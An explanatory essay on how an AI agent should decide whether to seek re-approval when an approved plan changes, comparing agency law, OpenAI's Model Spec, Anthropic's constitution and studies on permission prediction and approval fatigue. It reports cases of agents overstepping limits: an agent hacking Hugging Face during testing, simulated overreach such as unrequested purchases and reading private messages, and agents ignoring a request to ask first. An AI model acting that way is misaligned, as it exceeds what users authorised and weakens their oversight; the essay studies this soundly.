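According to DeMott, an agent under American law must owe the principal a duty of loyalty. The principal must also have the right to control the agent. The travel website Priceline once let customers bid for a hotel room by naming a price, an area and a minimum star rating. It accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and kept the difference without telling the customer. In Johnson v. Priceline.com, customers argued that Priceline was their agent and should have told them about this profit. A federal appeals court rejected the claim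 in 2013, essentially because the customers had no control over how Priceline found them a room.

AI agents seem closer to the legal definition than Priceline did, because a user can usually watch them work and send new instructions. But many work for more than one party. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 ranked the company's own rules above the instructions of developers, the businesses that build products on its models, and ranked developers' instructions above the user's. In one example, a shop instructed the model not to mention other stores unless the customer asked. The user may never see such instructions.

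The Restatement allows one agent to act for two principals in a deal between them, but the agent must tell each about the other and disclose facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. A travel company's agent that favours the company's preferred hotels would have difficulty meeting this standard if the user didn't know about the preference. OpenAI forbade its model to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. That deals with one conflict of interest, but the user still doesn't have an agent loyal only to her.

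For plan changes, borrowing the rules on authority and reporting without calling the agent a fiduciary may be simpler. When a hotel sells out and the agent books another, the user mostly needs the agent to understand what she wants and tell her what it has done. Fiduciary duties matter more when someone else gains from the substitution.

### An average, reasonable user and a strict scope

The rules that currently affect a model's behaviour most directly are its developer's. OpenAI added rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* compare the model to a consultant working under a scope of work, who may take only the actions and incur only the costs the client has explicitly or implicitly agreed to.

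In the version published that October, OpenAI told the model to assume by default that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", in order to avoid trivial questions. This is a reasonable-person standard for interpreting requests, but it combines the average person with the reasonable person, whom Tobia's experiments separate. An agent deciding how much to report could reach different answers depending on which of the two it considered.

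Evidence about the particular user also overrode the default. OpenAI told the model to consider the intent behind her instructions, along with contextual cues and her history. This is close to section 2.02, under which the agent relies first on what it knows about the principal and uses a reasonable interpretation where that knowledge is incomplete.

OpenAI's rules applied neither standard to actions outside the agreed scope, which covered the goals the agent could pursue, what it could spend or otherwise affect, and when it had to stop to ask. The agent had to stay within that scope without exception, even when going beyond it seemed likely to serve the user better. It had to seek approval if it couldn't finish the task within the scope, or if a wider scope would substantially improve the result. Similarly, the surgeon in the wrong-ear case needed consent whether or not a reasonable patient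 would have minded the switch.

OpenAI's rule is stricter than agency law in one respect. A human agent may act on a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, sometimes even on matters the principal never discussed. OpenAI's rule removes this flexibility once the agent reaches the edge of its scope, for good reason, because an agent that decides for itself which limits matter can decide badly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) cites an OpenAI agent that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing as an example of how models can break rules while pursuing an assigned goal.

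But the strict rule depends heavily on the wording of the scope. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to travel from San Francisco to London for meetings near Canary Wharf. The model proposes three nights at a nearby hotel and a total budget of $4,000, and asks her to confirm before it books anything.

Suppose she agrees, and the agent finds flights for $1,900, transfers for $200 and a hotel beside her meetings for $450 a night. That comes to $3,450. The hotel then sells out. Another hotel beside her meetings costs $640 a night, which would bring the total to

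$1,900 + $200 + 3 × $640 = $4,020.

The agent must ask before booking the second hotel, because it is $20 over the budget. A third hotel costs $450 and is one kilometre away, which is arguably still "near", so the agent can probably book it without asking. But a user with a bad hip would happily pay the extra $20 for the second hotel, and would want to know that the third is a kilometre away.

If the agent knows about her hip, it should see that a slightly larger budget would substantially improve the trip, and ask her about it. If it doesn't know, the strict rule doesn't protect her within the scope. A narrower scope that named the first hotel would have required the agent to ask about either replacement, but specifying every detail this way would lead to many questions. OpenAI warned that asking users to confirm too many trivial things could teach them to approve everything automatically.

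Much of what counts as material is therefore decided when the agent drafts the plan. OpenAI wanted a scope to settle the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values, which suggests a subjective standard. But an agent that doesn't know about her hip has no reason to ask about walking distances in particular.

### Bad surprises

Within the scope, the model had to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and the chance of "bad surprises". OpenAI defined a bad surprise as an unexpected and lasting bad outcome from actions that the user might not have intended to allow. Whether an outcome lasts can be judged more objectively than whether it is unexpected, which depends on the particular user. The word "might" also sets a low threshold, like the one the US Supreme Court rejected for proxy statements.

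If the model remained uncertain about what the user would prefer, OpenAI told it to make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable in any plausible situation. This differs slightly from a reasonable-person standard because the agent has to consider several possible users instead of one typical one. Some people who might have approved the London plan can't easily walk a kilometre, so a non-refundable room at the third hotel would suit most possible users but not all. A room with free cancellation would be acceptable to nearly everyone, as long as the agent tells the user about it in time to cancel.

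The same idea appears in an example where a user asks the model to delete old promotional messages from her email, and it suggests archiving them instead so that she can get them back. Archiving makes a mistake easy to correct, so the model doesn't need to predict which messages she would miss.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

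Users could not previously override the rule on side effects, but it is now a default that they can explicitly change. For example, a traveller can tell the agent that she prefers a cheap non-refundable room to a cancellable one. The change may make little practical difference, because she could already agree to acceptable side effects as part of the scope, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was sorry to see it.

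OpenAI also added guidance on how to use what the model knows about a person. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants help comparing job offers. The model can use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows them the assumption and lets them correct it. In the trip example, the agent might choose the nearer hotel and tell the traveler it did so because of her hip, so that she can correct it if her hip has recovered.

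Under another passage, the model should consider how a user might feel after more thought or information, and can point out something she may regret, such as sending an angry email. But it must not treat a prediction about what she might eventually decide as if she had already decided it. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of doctors who guess that a patient would rather not know about a risk.

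This passage is about a user who might change her mind, and how far it applies to a substitute hotel is less clear. An agent that books a substitute is also predicting that she would approve. If it could never act on such predictions, it would have to ask about every gap in her instructions, which would defeat the purpose of having a scope. The passage makes most sense as a ban on using a prediction to override or replace a decision that is hers to make.

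Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. An angry email is an easy case because nothing is lost by asking the sender first. A hotel room that may be gone in five minutes would be a more useful test.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies more on judgement than the Model Spec does, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules.

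Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a person's immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should also consider the deeper goals behind a request and the unstated preferences that a good response should respect. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. She probably also wants Claude to keep using the same programming language, even if she doesn't say so.

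On the London trip, the user's immediate desire is a room near Canary Wharf, and her final goal is to get to her meetings. She could easily have an unstated preference for not walking far. These are all hers, so the standard is subjective in principle. But if she has given no sign of what she prefers, Claude can only infer it from what people in her situation usually want. What a reasonable traveller would want is then evidence of what she wants, and any sign that she is different should outweigh it. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants.

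The example of the extra bugs distinguishes telling the user about something from acting on it, much as the Restatement does. If Claude notices a better hotel has become available, it can mention this without switching the booking.

The constitution also includes something like a professional standard. It suggests that Claude consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways Claude differs from a human. Among other things, such a professional stays within what they have been asked and authorised to do. This standard is more demanding than the Bolam test, which a doctor could meet by doing what some responsible colleagues would do. It could also favour the user with the bad hip, since an excellent travel agent asks about walking before choosing a hotel.

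Anthropic's guidance on when Claude should check in is mainly about balancing the delay from waiting against the harm from a mistake. Stopping for a reply can waste a lot of time during a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it continues with other work, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This doesn't settle whether to judge the kilometre by the user's view or a reasonable person's, but Claude has less need to settle that if the user can cancel the room.

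### Applying the rules to a sold-out hotel

| Situation | Restatement of Agency | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has said nothing about walking | Do what a reasonable agent would think she wants | Assume an average, reasonable user, and avoid bad surprises | Infer her likely goals and unstated preferences |
| She has mentioned her hip | Take it into account, and tell her about the distance | Let the context outweigh the default | Treat it as part of what she wants |
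| The best replacement exceeds her budget by $20 | Usually ask, because she set a limit | Ask, even if the replacement is clearly better for her | Stay within what she authorised, and raise the option with her |
| She doesn't reply | Act only on the authority she has already given | Stay within the scope, and stop when its time limit expires | Continue with other work, and be careful with anything destructive |

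The table leaves out a common case, in which a replacement stays within the user's limits and she seems unlikely to mind it. A human agent would have to consider whether she would want to hear about it. OpenAI told the model to communicate side effects, and Anthropic wants Claude to make its choices clear, but neither gave a threshold for when a substitution needs its own message rather than a mention in the final summary.

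OpenAI's sections on scope and side effects also did not explain how to count a series of small changes. Suppose the agent switches the London hotel to one a kilometre away, then books a flight that arrives two hours later, then replaces a private transfer with a train. Each change might be within the scope and seem minor compared with the previous version of the plan. Together, they would mean that the user arrives late, takes a train with her luggage and walks further from the station. The US Department of Transportation dealt with this problem for flights by comparing each new schedule with the original one. An AI agent could do the same if it kept a copy of the plan the user approved.

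## How well can an agent tell what matters to one user, and what does asking cost?

An agent that keeps a copy of the approved plan can see exactly how a new booking differs from the old one, but it still has to find out whether the user minds. It can predict this from what it knows about her and other people, or it can ask her. Recent studies have measured how well each approach works, though most concern permissions rather than changed plans.

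A data permission lets an agent share information, such as the traveller's passport number with an airline, and a tool permission lets it take an action, such as charging her card or deleting a file. Neither settles whether she would accept a different hotel. She might let the agent share her passport number and charge her card for any room within her budget, but still object to a hotel that is a kilometre farther away.

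### Predicting what someone will share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary AI assistant. In 20 questions about tasks such as booking a flight, participants decided which data the assistant could share with which tool. They could allow or refuse each item permanently or just once. Five questions included data that the task didn't need, to imitate an agent's mistakes.

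The researchers then tested how well software could predict the permanent answers. They gave a language model a short description of each person (age group, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy) and some of that person's earlier decisions, and it predicted the next one. A separate program looked for people with similar answers and based its suggestions on those people's choices. When this program's confidence was high, the researchers added its suggestions to the language model's instructions. They tested the combined system only on questions whose answers it had not yet been given.

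| Method | Correct | Items the person would never share, but the method would | Items the person would always share, but the method would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Combined system, no past decisions | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| Combined system, 1 to 4 past queries | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| Combined system, full history | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first row follows from counting, since 5,244 of the 7,563 permanent answers were to share. When the system had no past decisions to work from, it was right slightly less often than a rule of sharing everything. That comparison is a little unfair to the system, because the rule would also share every item that people had said the assistant must never share. But it shows how poorly a person's age, education and general attitudes predict what she will accept.

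Past decisions helped much more. Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, and the full history of up to 16 queries raised it to 85.1%. Even with the full history, the system would have shared about one in seven of the items that people had ruled out.

It could avoid most of its mistakes by answering only when it was confident, but the user would then have to answer most of the questions herself. With a strict confidence threshold, its predictions were 94.4% accurate, but it made them for only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user. If it decided all 100, it would get about 15 wrong.

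These figures probably make people look more predictable than they are. When the assistant asked for data it needed, participants gave permanent answers only about 45% of the time. The researchers didn't test the system on the other answers, which applied to one occasion only, and they left out people who had given permanent answers in fewer than five scenarios. The test therefore concentrated on decisions that people were willing to make permanently. Each participant also answered in a single session of about 18 minutes, and the researchers didn't check whether they would have answered the same way a month later.

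### Users who don't fit the pattern

The system was 97.6% accurate for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% accurate for the fifth it predicted worst. The hardest people to predict tended to be those who shared data freely in some areas of life but not in others. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home, but tended to refuse when the task involved shopping, money or social life. The system predicted this person's decisions correctly 49% of the time. It seems to have predicted that they would share financial data when it had more examples of their decisions about travel and health, and that they would refuse to share travel and health data when it had more examples of refusals.

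Wu and colleagues call such users inconsistent, meaning only that their answers varied from one area to another. This participant may have had a clear principle that the system failed to find. A traveller who accepted every change of hotel for years, then refused one because the new hotel was uphill, could look equally inconsistent.

Data from other people didn't solve the problem. Suggestions based on similar people were right 89.5% of the time for the users the system predicted worst, compared with 99.5% for those it predicted best. The language model tended to follow the suggestions even when they were wrong. When a user has unusual preferences, the system has fewer similar people to learn from.

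Accuracy also depended on how much people agreed. The system was always right about fitness goals, which nearly everyone was willing to share. It was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, and it would have withheld them in 87.5% of the cases where the person was willing to share them. A general standard has the same weakness, since it works well only where almost everyone gives the same answer.

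An agent has little choice but to use a general standard for a new user, because it has only weak clues about her, such as her age. A personal standard becomes more practical after even a few decisions, provided they are relevant. Knowing which data she shares with her calendar, for example, won't tell the agent what matters to her about her hip. This is a reason to apply a personal standard only where the agent has relevant knowledge of the user.

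### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

Doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared such predictions with patients' own answers about hypothetical treatments. Relatives and other representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment preferences with them. Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that the most common preference among elderly patients predicted an individual's choices about life-sustaining treatment as accurately as the representative that person had chosen.

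The 68% for relatives and the 85.1% for software come from tests too different to show that software knows people better than their families do. Accuracy depends on how often people give the same answer, which may differ between decisions about sharing data and refusing a ventilator. The software had also seen each participant make very similar decisions in the same session, whereas few relatives have seen the patient make a similar choice about life support. In addition, the software's score covers only firm answers. A fair comparison would have relatives and software predict the same decisions with the same information.

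The medical studies still suggest that an agent will often misjudge what a user wants, at least on matters the user has never mentioned. If a husband often misjudges his wife's wishes after forty years of marriage, an agent that has known her for a week will too.

### Estimating what a reasonable person would think

An agent that can't predict what matters to a particular user might do better at estimating what people in general would find reasonable. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel compared more than 10,000 simulated judgements by language models with those of human participants in several legal contexts. Some models reproduced the patterns in people's answers. In negligence cases, they gave more weight to what others do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost, as the participants in Jaeger's experiments did.

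This is encouraging for a reasonable-person standard, because the agent could apply that standard to a stranger. But a model can respond to the same considerations as people and still set the threshold in the wrong place. It might correctly judge that a longer walk makes a hotel change more serious, but think people start to mind at three kilometres when most mind at one. Negligence cases also concern blame, and a model that predicts Americans' judgments well may be wrong about Germans'.

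Judging how far to go without asking seems to be harder for current models. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in 23 combinations of model and agent software. Simulated users differed in whether they wanted the agent to prepare work, suggest it, or carry it out without asking, and their preferences could change from one task to the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5, acted at the preferred level 52.4% of the time, and the others did so between 39% and 51% of the time. The tests used simulated users and ran the models without extended reasoning, so performance in real use could be better or worse.

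The researchers also had other language models rate how much a user would trust each agent. These ratings followed the quality of the agent's work more closely than its respect for the user's preferences. A developer that relies on one model to check another could therefore miss an agent that does good work but doesn't ask for permission when it should.

### Three ways of asking

If prediction is unreliable, the agent can ask the user instead. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three ways of asking with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, errands and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and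 reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For another, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and referring ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants wrote four rules before the day began, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule allowed that kind of action, required the agent to ask first, or forbade it.

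| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of questions during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules written in advance blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than approving every action. They blocked about 14 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone who joined the study late went into the rules group, so the assignment was not fully random. The results were similar among the 94 people who joined earlier.

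Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision until a case came up. The agent asked them about 199 cases of overreach, and they approved 133, which was most of the 148 that ran under the rules. The other 15 went ahead automatically.

The way the rules worked could explain part of the high approval rate. Someone who strongly objected to an agent reading her messages could forbid it, and the agent would then never ask her. But this can't explain the whole difference. When actions that ran or stopped automatically are included, about 60% of all overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% among people who approved every action. People may have felt protected by the rules they had written and so examined each request less closely, but the study can't show whether they did. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

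### What an approval shows

An approval can mean that the user wanted the action. When the agent asked to call the airport and confirm the flight, everyone in the rules group who saw the request agreed, as did more than 80% of people in the other groups. Yan had classified the call as overreach because it wasn't part of the assigned task, not because participants minded.

Other approvals are harder to interpret. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want the agent to handle similar situations. In the rules group, 56 later requests involved a kind of overreach that the participant had said the agent should never carry out, and participants approved 24 of them. Nearly half the group (17 of 35) approved at least one such request. They may have changed their minds when they saw a concrete example, found the earlier question too abstract, or clicked "allow" without much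 thought.

People also approve things because they trust the agent's account of what it needs. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants who wrongly believed a task required a piece of data agreed to share it about 78% of the time. If an agent tells a traveller that the only suitable room is a kilometre away, her approval may depend on a claim she can't easily check.

A user's approval gives the agent permission to act, but it doesn't show as clearly that the change didn't matter to her. In Escobar, the government's payments were strong evidence that a violation was immaterial only if officials knew about it. A user who approves a new hotel without noticing its location doesn't know she will have to walk farther. If the agent records that she doesn't mind longer walks, it will carry that mistake over to her next trip.

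An agent can also misread a refusal. A traveller who turns down a substitute hotel may dislike its location, its price or staying in a hotel at all. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that software distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach, and that it not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

### How carefully people read requests

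Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, since people don't always notice such changes in themselves. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

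The researchers also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. This is often taken as a sign of approval fatigue, in which repeated requests lead people to agree without reading, but it could also mean that users read every request and about 93% were harmless. Either way, a user approves about 13 requests for each one she refuses, which makes it easy to approve the next one out of habit.

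People seem to pay more attention when a request looks dangerous or strange. In the survey, 76.6% said they were more careful when an agent wanted to write or delete something or get more access, and 63.6% when a request was unexpected. A substitute hotel may get little extra attention because it doesn't look dangerous. If the message gives the price and star rating first, a traveller with a bad hip could easily approve the hotel before she reads the address.

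Asking a user can take much longer than the time she spends on the decision. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each, but they had nothing else to do. A real user may be in a meeting or asleep, and the agent then has to wait for her answer.

Oh and colleagues also found that timing matters when they asked 30 people to judge situations in which an agent offered unrequested help. Only 26.7% would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing, while 97.8% would accept help prepared while they were away, even if it needed correcting the next morning. These were offers of help rather than questions, but a question can break someone's concentration in the same way. An agent with a day to spare could collect several questions and ask them together, though this won't work for a hotel room that may be gone in five minutes.

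### Complaints about abandoned plans

The largest source of evidence on changed plans is user complaints. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

In all, 763 of these reports (11.5%) involved departures from the expected way of doing the task, such as a plan the user had approved. Another 863 (13%) involved violations of an explicit instruction. Only 35 (0.5%) involved agents that stuck to a plan after events had made it unsuitable, such as an agent that buys a ticket to a cancelled festival.

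The 11.5% is a share of complaints and doesn't show how often agents abandon plans. People are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a small one, and much of the discussion came from communities interested in coding. The search program was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures in a test against human judgements. Users can also only report failures they notice. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users about different kinds of failure, the kinds they rated most serious were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice.

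Complaints that an agent had taken a serious step without asking outnumbered complaints about unnecessary questions by 276 to 81. This is weak evidence that agents ask too little, because users are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a question that wasted a few seconds. Asking too many questions causes many small annoyances that users may never report.

### Users who change their minds halfway

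An agent that asks a user at the start what she wants can still misjudge it later, because her idea of a good result may change. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. Several changed their goals after seeing part of the result. For example, they added dishes to a restaurant order once they saw the menu, or asked for a comparison of restaurants after the original one's website caused problems.

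They also had preferences that nobody had thought to specify. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Daily ticket prices varied, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. An agent that followed the original request exactly would still have had to choose between these possibilities.

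This makes it harder to say what counts as a plan change. If the user's aim has changed, the approved plan may no longer describe what she wants, and departing from it may bring the result closer to her new aim. But the agent can't safely assume her aim has changed just because people sometimes change their minds.

When the agent changed its plan, three participants wanted it to show more clearly what had changed. Others wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal, and two preferred to answer several questions in one interruption. For the sold-out hotel, the agent might therefore tell her that the price and class are the same, that the new hotel is one kilometre further away, and that it has assumed she can walk that far. She could then correct the assumption without working out why the distance mattered.

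The researchers ran a similar second study, also with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. They showed participants an agent's finished work in different formats and asked whether its answer was correct. Participants recognised wrong answers 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of its steps. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. People who missed errors often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

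In a third study, also with 12 people, an improved version of the list helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their overall accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the ordinary display.

### The cost of not asking

An agent that doesn't ask can lose the user's trust even if nothing goes wrong. Oh and colleagues showed 30 participants records of an agent working for a fictional user over a week. In one example, a user taking a language class had told the agent always to get her confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. The agent asked the first time, but two days later it added a session without asking, at a time when she was free, and told her what it had done.

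On a five-point scale, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, even though its work was correct. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when an agent started respecting them again. When an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants thought its final action was appropriate.

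Trust fell even though the agent reported the new calendar entry immediately, so telling a user afterwards doesn't make up for ignoring a request to be asked first. But this user had given a clear instruction and repeated it. The loss might be much smaller if she had never said anything and the agent had guessed sensibly about a minor change. Participants were also judging someone else's agent, and might have been more or less forgiving if the calendar had been their own.

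### From permissions to plans

None of these experiments measured which substitutes people would accept after part of an approved plan had failed. The prediction results are the hardest to apply here. A phone number is the same data each time an agent wants to share it, so past decisions about sharing it are a good guide. A substitute hotel combines a price, a location and cancellation terms, and whether the traveller would accept it depends on what else is available. The 85.1% figure is therefore not an estimate of how well an agent could predict a traveller's reaction to a changed booking. It is more plausible that a few relevant past decisions would still help a lot and that unusual users would still be hard to predict.

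The evidence on tool permissions may apply more directly, because an agent can ask about a new hotel with the same kind of message and buttons. People who learn to click "allow" without reading will probably do so whatever the message is about. But most of the evidence of fatigue comes from software workers who see many requests in a day, and a traveller who gets two questions a month may read both carefully.

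Yan's experiment comes closest to a changed plan, since several of the actions added something to a trip. But a user who refused the lounge pass still had her flight, while a traveller who refuses the only available hotel may have nowhere to sleep. She could therefore approve the hotel reluctantly, and her approval would be even weaker evidence of whether the change mattered to her.

A better experiment would record what people care about before they approve a plan, make part of the plan fail, and offer some of them a substitute that conflicts with a concern they had mentioned. It could measure what they notice, what they accept and what they later regret. It would also need to deliberately include people with unusual needs, because in an ordinary sample of 100 travellers, only a few might mind the extra kilometre, and an agent that never mentioned it would appear to do very well.

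## Which standard should an agent apply to a changed plan?

Nobody has measured which substitutes users would accept, so when the first hotel has sold out, an agent must judge whether to book another or ask. It could assess the new hotel as a reasonable traveller would, assess it as this user would, or start with the reasonable traveller's view and adjust for what it knows about the user.

### A reasonable traveller's view

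Under the reasonable-person standard, an agent should seek re-approval when a reasonable person who had accepted the plan would want to reconsider it. One argument for this standard is that the agent must decide before it books, and with a new user it has little to go on except general knowledge of what travellers mind. Others, such as the developer or a court, may also need to check the decision later, which is easier if the test doesn't depend on the user's private preferences. The standard also lets the agent judge a change without collecting a profile of the user.

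Researchers already judge coding agents by a reasonable-user standard. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) extended 100 real coding sessions into 900 tests in which an agent had a chance to do more than its user had asked. A language model judged each result by determining the agent's "effective mandate", or what a reasonable user would understand herself to have authorised, given her request, her limits, any permissive phrases such as "do whatever it takes" and anything she had already approved. It also assessed whether a reasonable user who saw everything the agent had done would be surprised or annoyed. The judge had no information about the users beyond the transcripts.

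One objection is that the standard is less predictable than it sounds. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that applying a legal standard such as reasonable care takes judgement, and two careful people could disagree about whether a reasonable traveller would mind a hotel a kilometre from the approved one. But developers can write rules for the common cases, such as allowing any hotel of the same class and price within 500 metres of the original, and leave only the other cases to judgement.

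The user who walks with difficulty is a bigger problem for the standard. Counting her bad hip as part of her position would protect her only if the agent knew about it, so the standard can't protect her without a profile.

The argument for using a single reasonable investor as the standard is also much weaker here, because an agent writes to each user separately. One rule can still give different results for different users, just as a pharmacist follows one rule about allergies but gives different patients different drugs. This answers defenders who may point out, correctly, that a developer trains one model for millions of people and has to test how it behaves.

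### This user's own view

The first argument for the subjective standard is that the agent may spend the user's money only because she approved a plan, and what she approved depends on what she meant. If she accepted the first hotel because it was next to the station, she has not accepted one a kilometre away, whatever other travellers would have meant by saying yes. The agent also has only one principal and can probably reach her, so it can ask when it is unsure what she meant.

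An agent that can't tell in advance which changes matter to her still doesn't have to ask about all of them, down to the taxi firm and the row on the plane, because most of the answers would change nothing. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a way to measure how much an answer matters. An agent has to make a plan while a person holds some of the missing facts, and a program calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if each fact stayed unknown. Some facts are included as controls and don't affect the best plan, so a question about one of them is wasted, however uncertain the agent is about the answer.

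But to know which questions are worth asking, the agent needs some idea of what she is likely to care about, and with a stranger that idea has to come from other people. A defender of the subjective standard can accept this, because the standard defines the correct decision and leaves open how the agent should reach it. On this view, a change that mattered to her was material even if the agent acted sensibly and could not have known. The agent then made an honest mistake and should help to put it right.

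Another objection is that she may have no view about the kilometre until somebody asks her. Some users do form their preferences halfway through a task. This makes it harder to say that the agent is discovering what she wants, but it doesn't justify using the reasonable traveller's view instead, because she is the person entitled to form a view about her trip.

### A default that the agent revises

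Supporters of the two-limb test accept part of both arguments. With a user it doesn't know, an agent can only rely on general expectations. Once the agent has better information, it would be perverse to ignore that information and book a hotel the agent has good reason to think the user can't reach. The agent should therefore seek re-approval if a reasonable person in the user's position would want to reconsider, or if it knows or should know that this user would.

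If "should know" covers what she told any part of the system, but not records she shared for some other purpose, critics have less reason to worry that the standard rewards agents that forget and developers that collect too much data.

The objection that people who reveal more get better protection is harder to answer. A user who would rather not discuss her health with software gets only the default. No wording of the test can remove this unfairness, but the agent can reduce it by asking at the planning stage, "If I have to change the hotel, what has to stay the same?" She can then say that the hotel must be within 200 metres of the station without mentioning her hip.

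### When a question is worth its cost

An agent will often think that a user might object but probably won't. A simple rule for these cases is to ask if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that this user would withdraw or alter her approval if she understood the change, L is the loss if the agent proceeds wrongly, and c is the cost of asking. If the agent goes ahead in many similar cases, it causes the loss L in a fraction p of them, so its average loss is p × L. If it asks every time, it avoids that loss but pays c every time.

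All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | p | L | p × L | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has said nothing about walking | 4% | $100 | $4 | $5 | No |
| She walks with difficulty, and the agent knows | 60% | $100 | $60 | $5 | Yes |
| She walks with difficulty, but she can cancel the room for free | 60% | $5 | $3 | $5 | No, but tell her at once |
| She has said nothing about walking, but the booking is for a month and non-refundable | 4% | $300 | $12 | $5 | Yes |

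The 4% comes from the reasonable-person standard, as an estimate of how many travellers would object to the extra kilometre. The agent then revises it using what it knows about the user. Suppose that 400 of every 10,000 travellers would object, and that 144 of those 400 have asked for wheelchair assistance at the airport. Of the 9,600 who wouldn't object, 96 have asked for it. So 240 travellers have asked for assistance and 144 of them would object, which makes p 60% for a user who has asked. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes personalised agents in similar terms. The agent starts with expectations based on the user's history and refines them using what she does during the task.

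A developer with no records of past objections might get a starting value from a language model, since models can reproduce some patterns in people's judgements. In Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), models, like people, judged hidden fees more enforceable than fair. This finding also suggests caution about p, because an agent that predicts only whether users will put up with a fee can miss that they think it unfair, which is a good reason to mention it.

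*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats notifying the user, the time she spends answering and the delay to the task as separate costs of asking. In the hotel example, most of the $5 might reflect the risk that somebody else takes the room while the agent waits. Waiting costs less if the agent can hold the room or book the flights in the meantime. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the user can answer while the work continues.

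The rule compares asking with going ahead, but the agent can also skip the room and look for another. If p is 99%, it has little reason to ask and should keep looking. And a question helps only if the user notices the problem. Suppose p is 8%, so that p × L is $8, but half of the users who would object approve without reading the address. The question then saves only $4 on average, less than the $5 cost of asking. The best remedy is a clearer message that puts the extra kilometre first.

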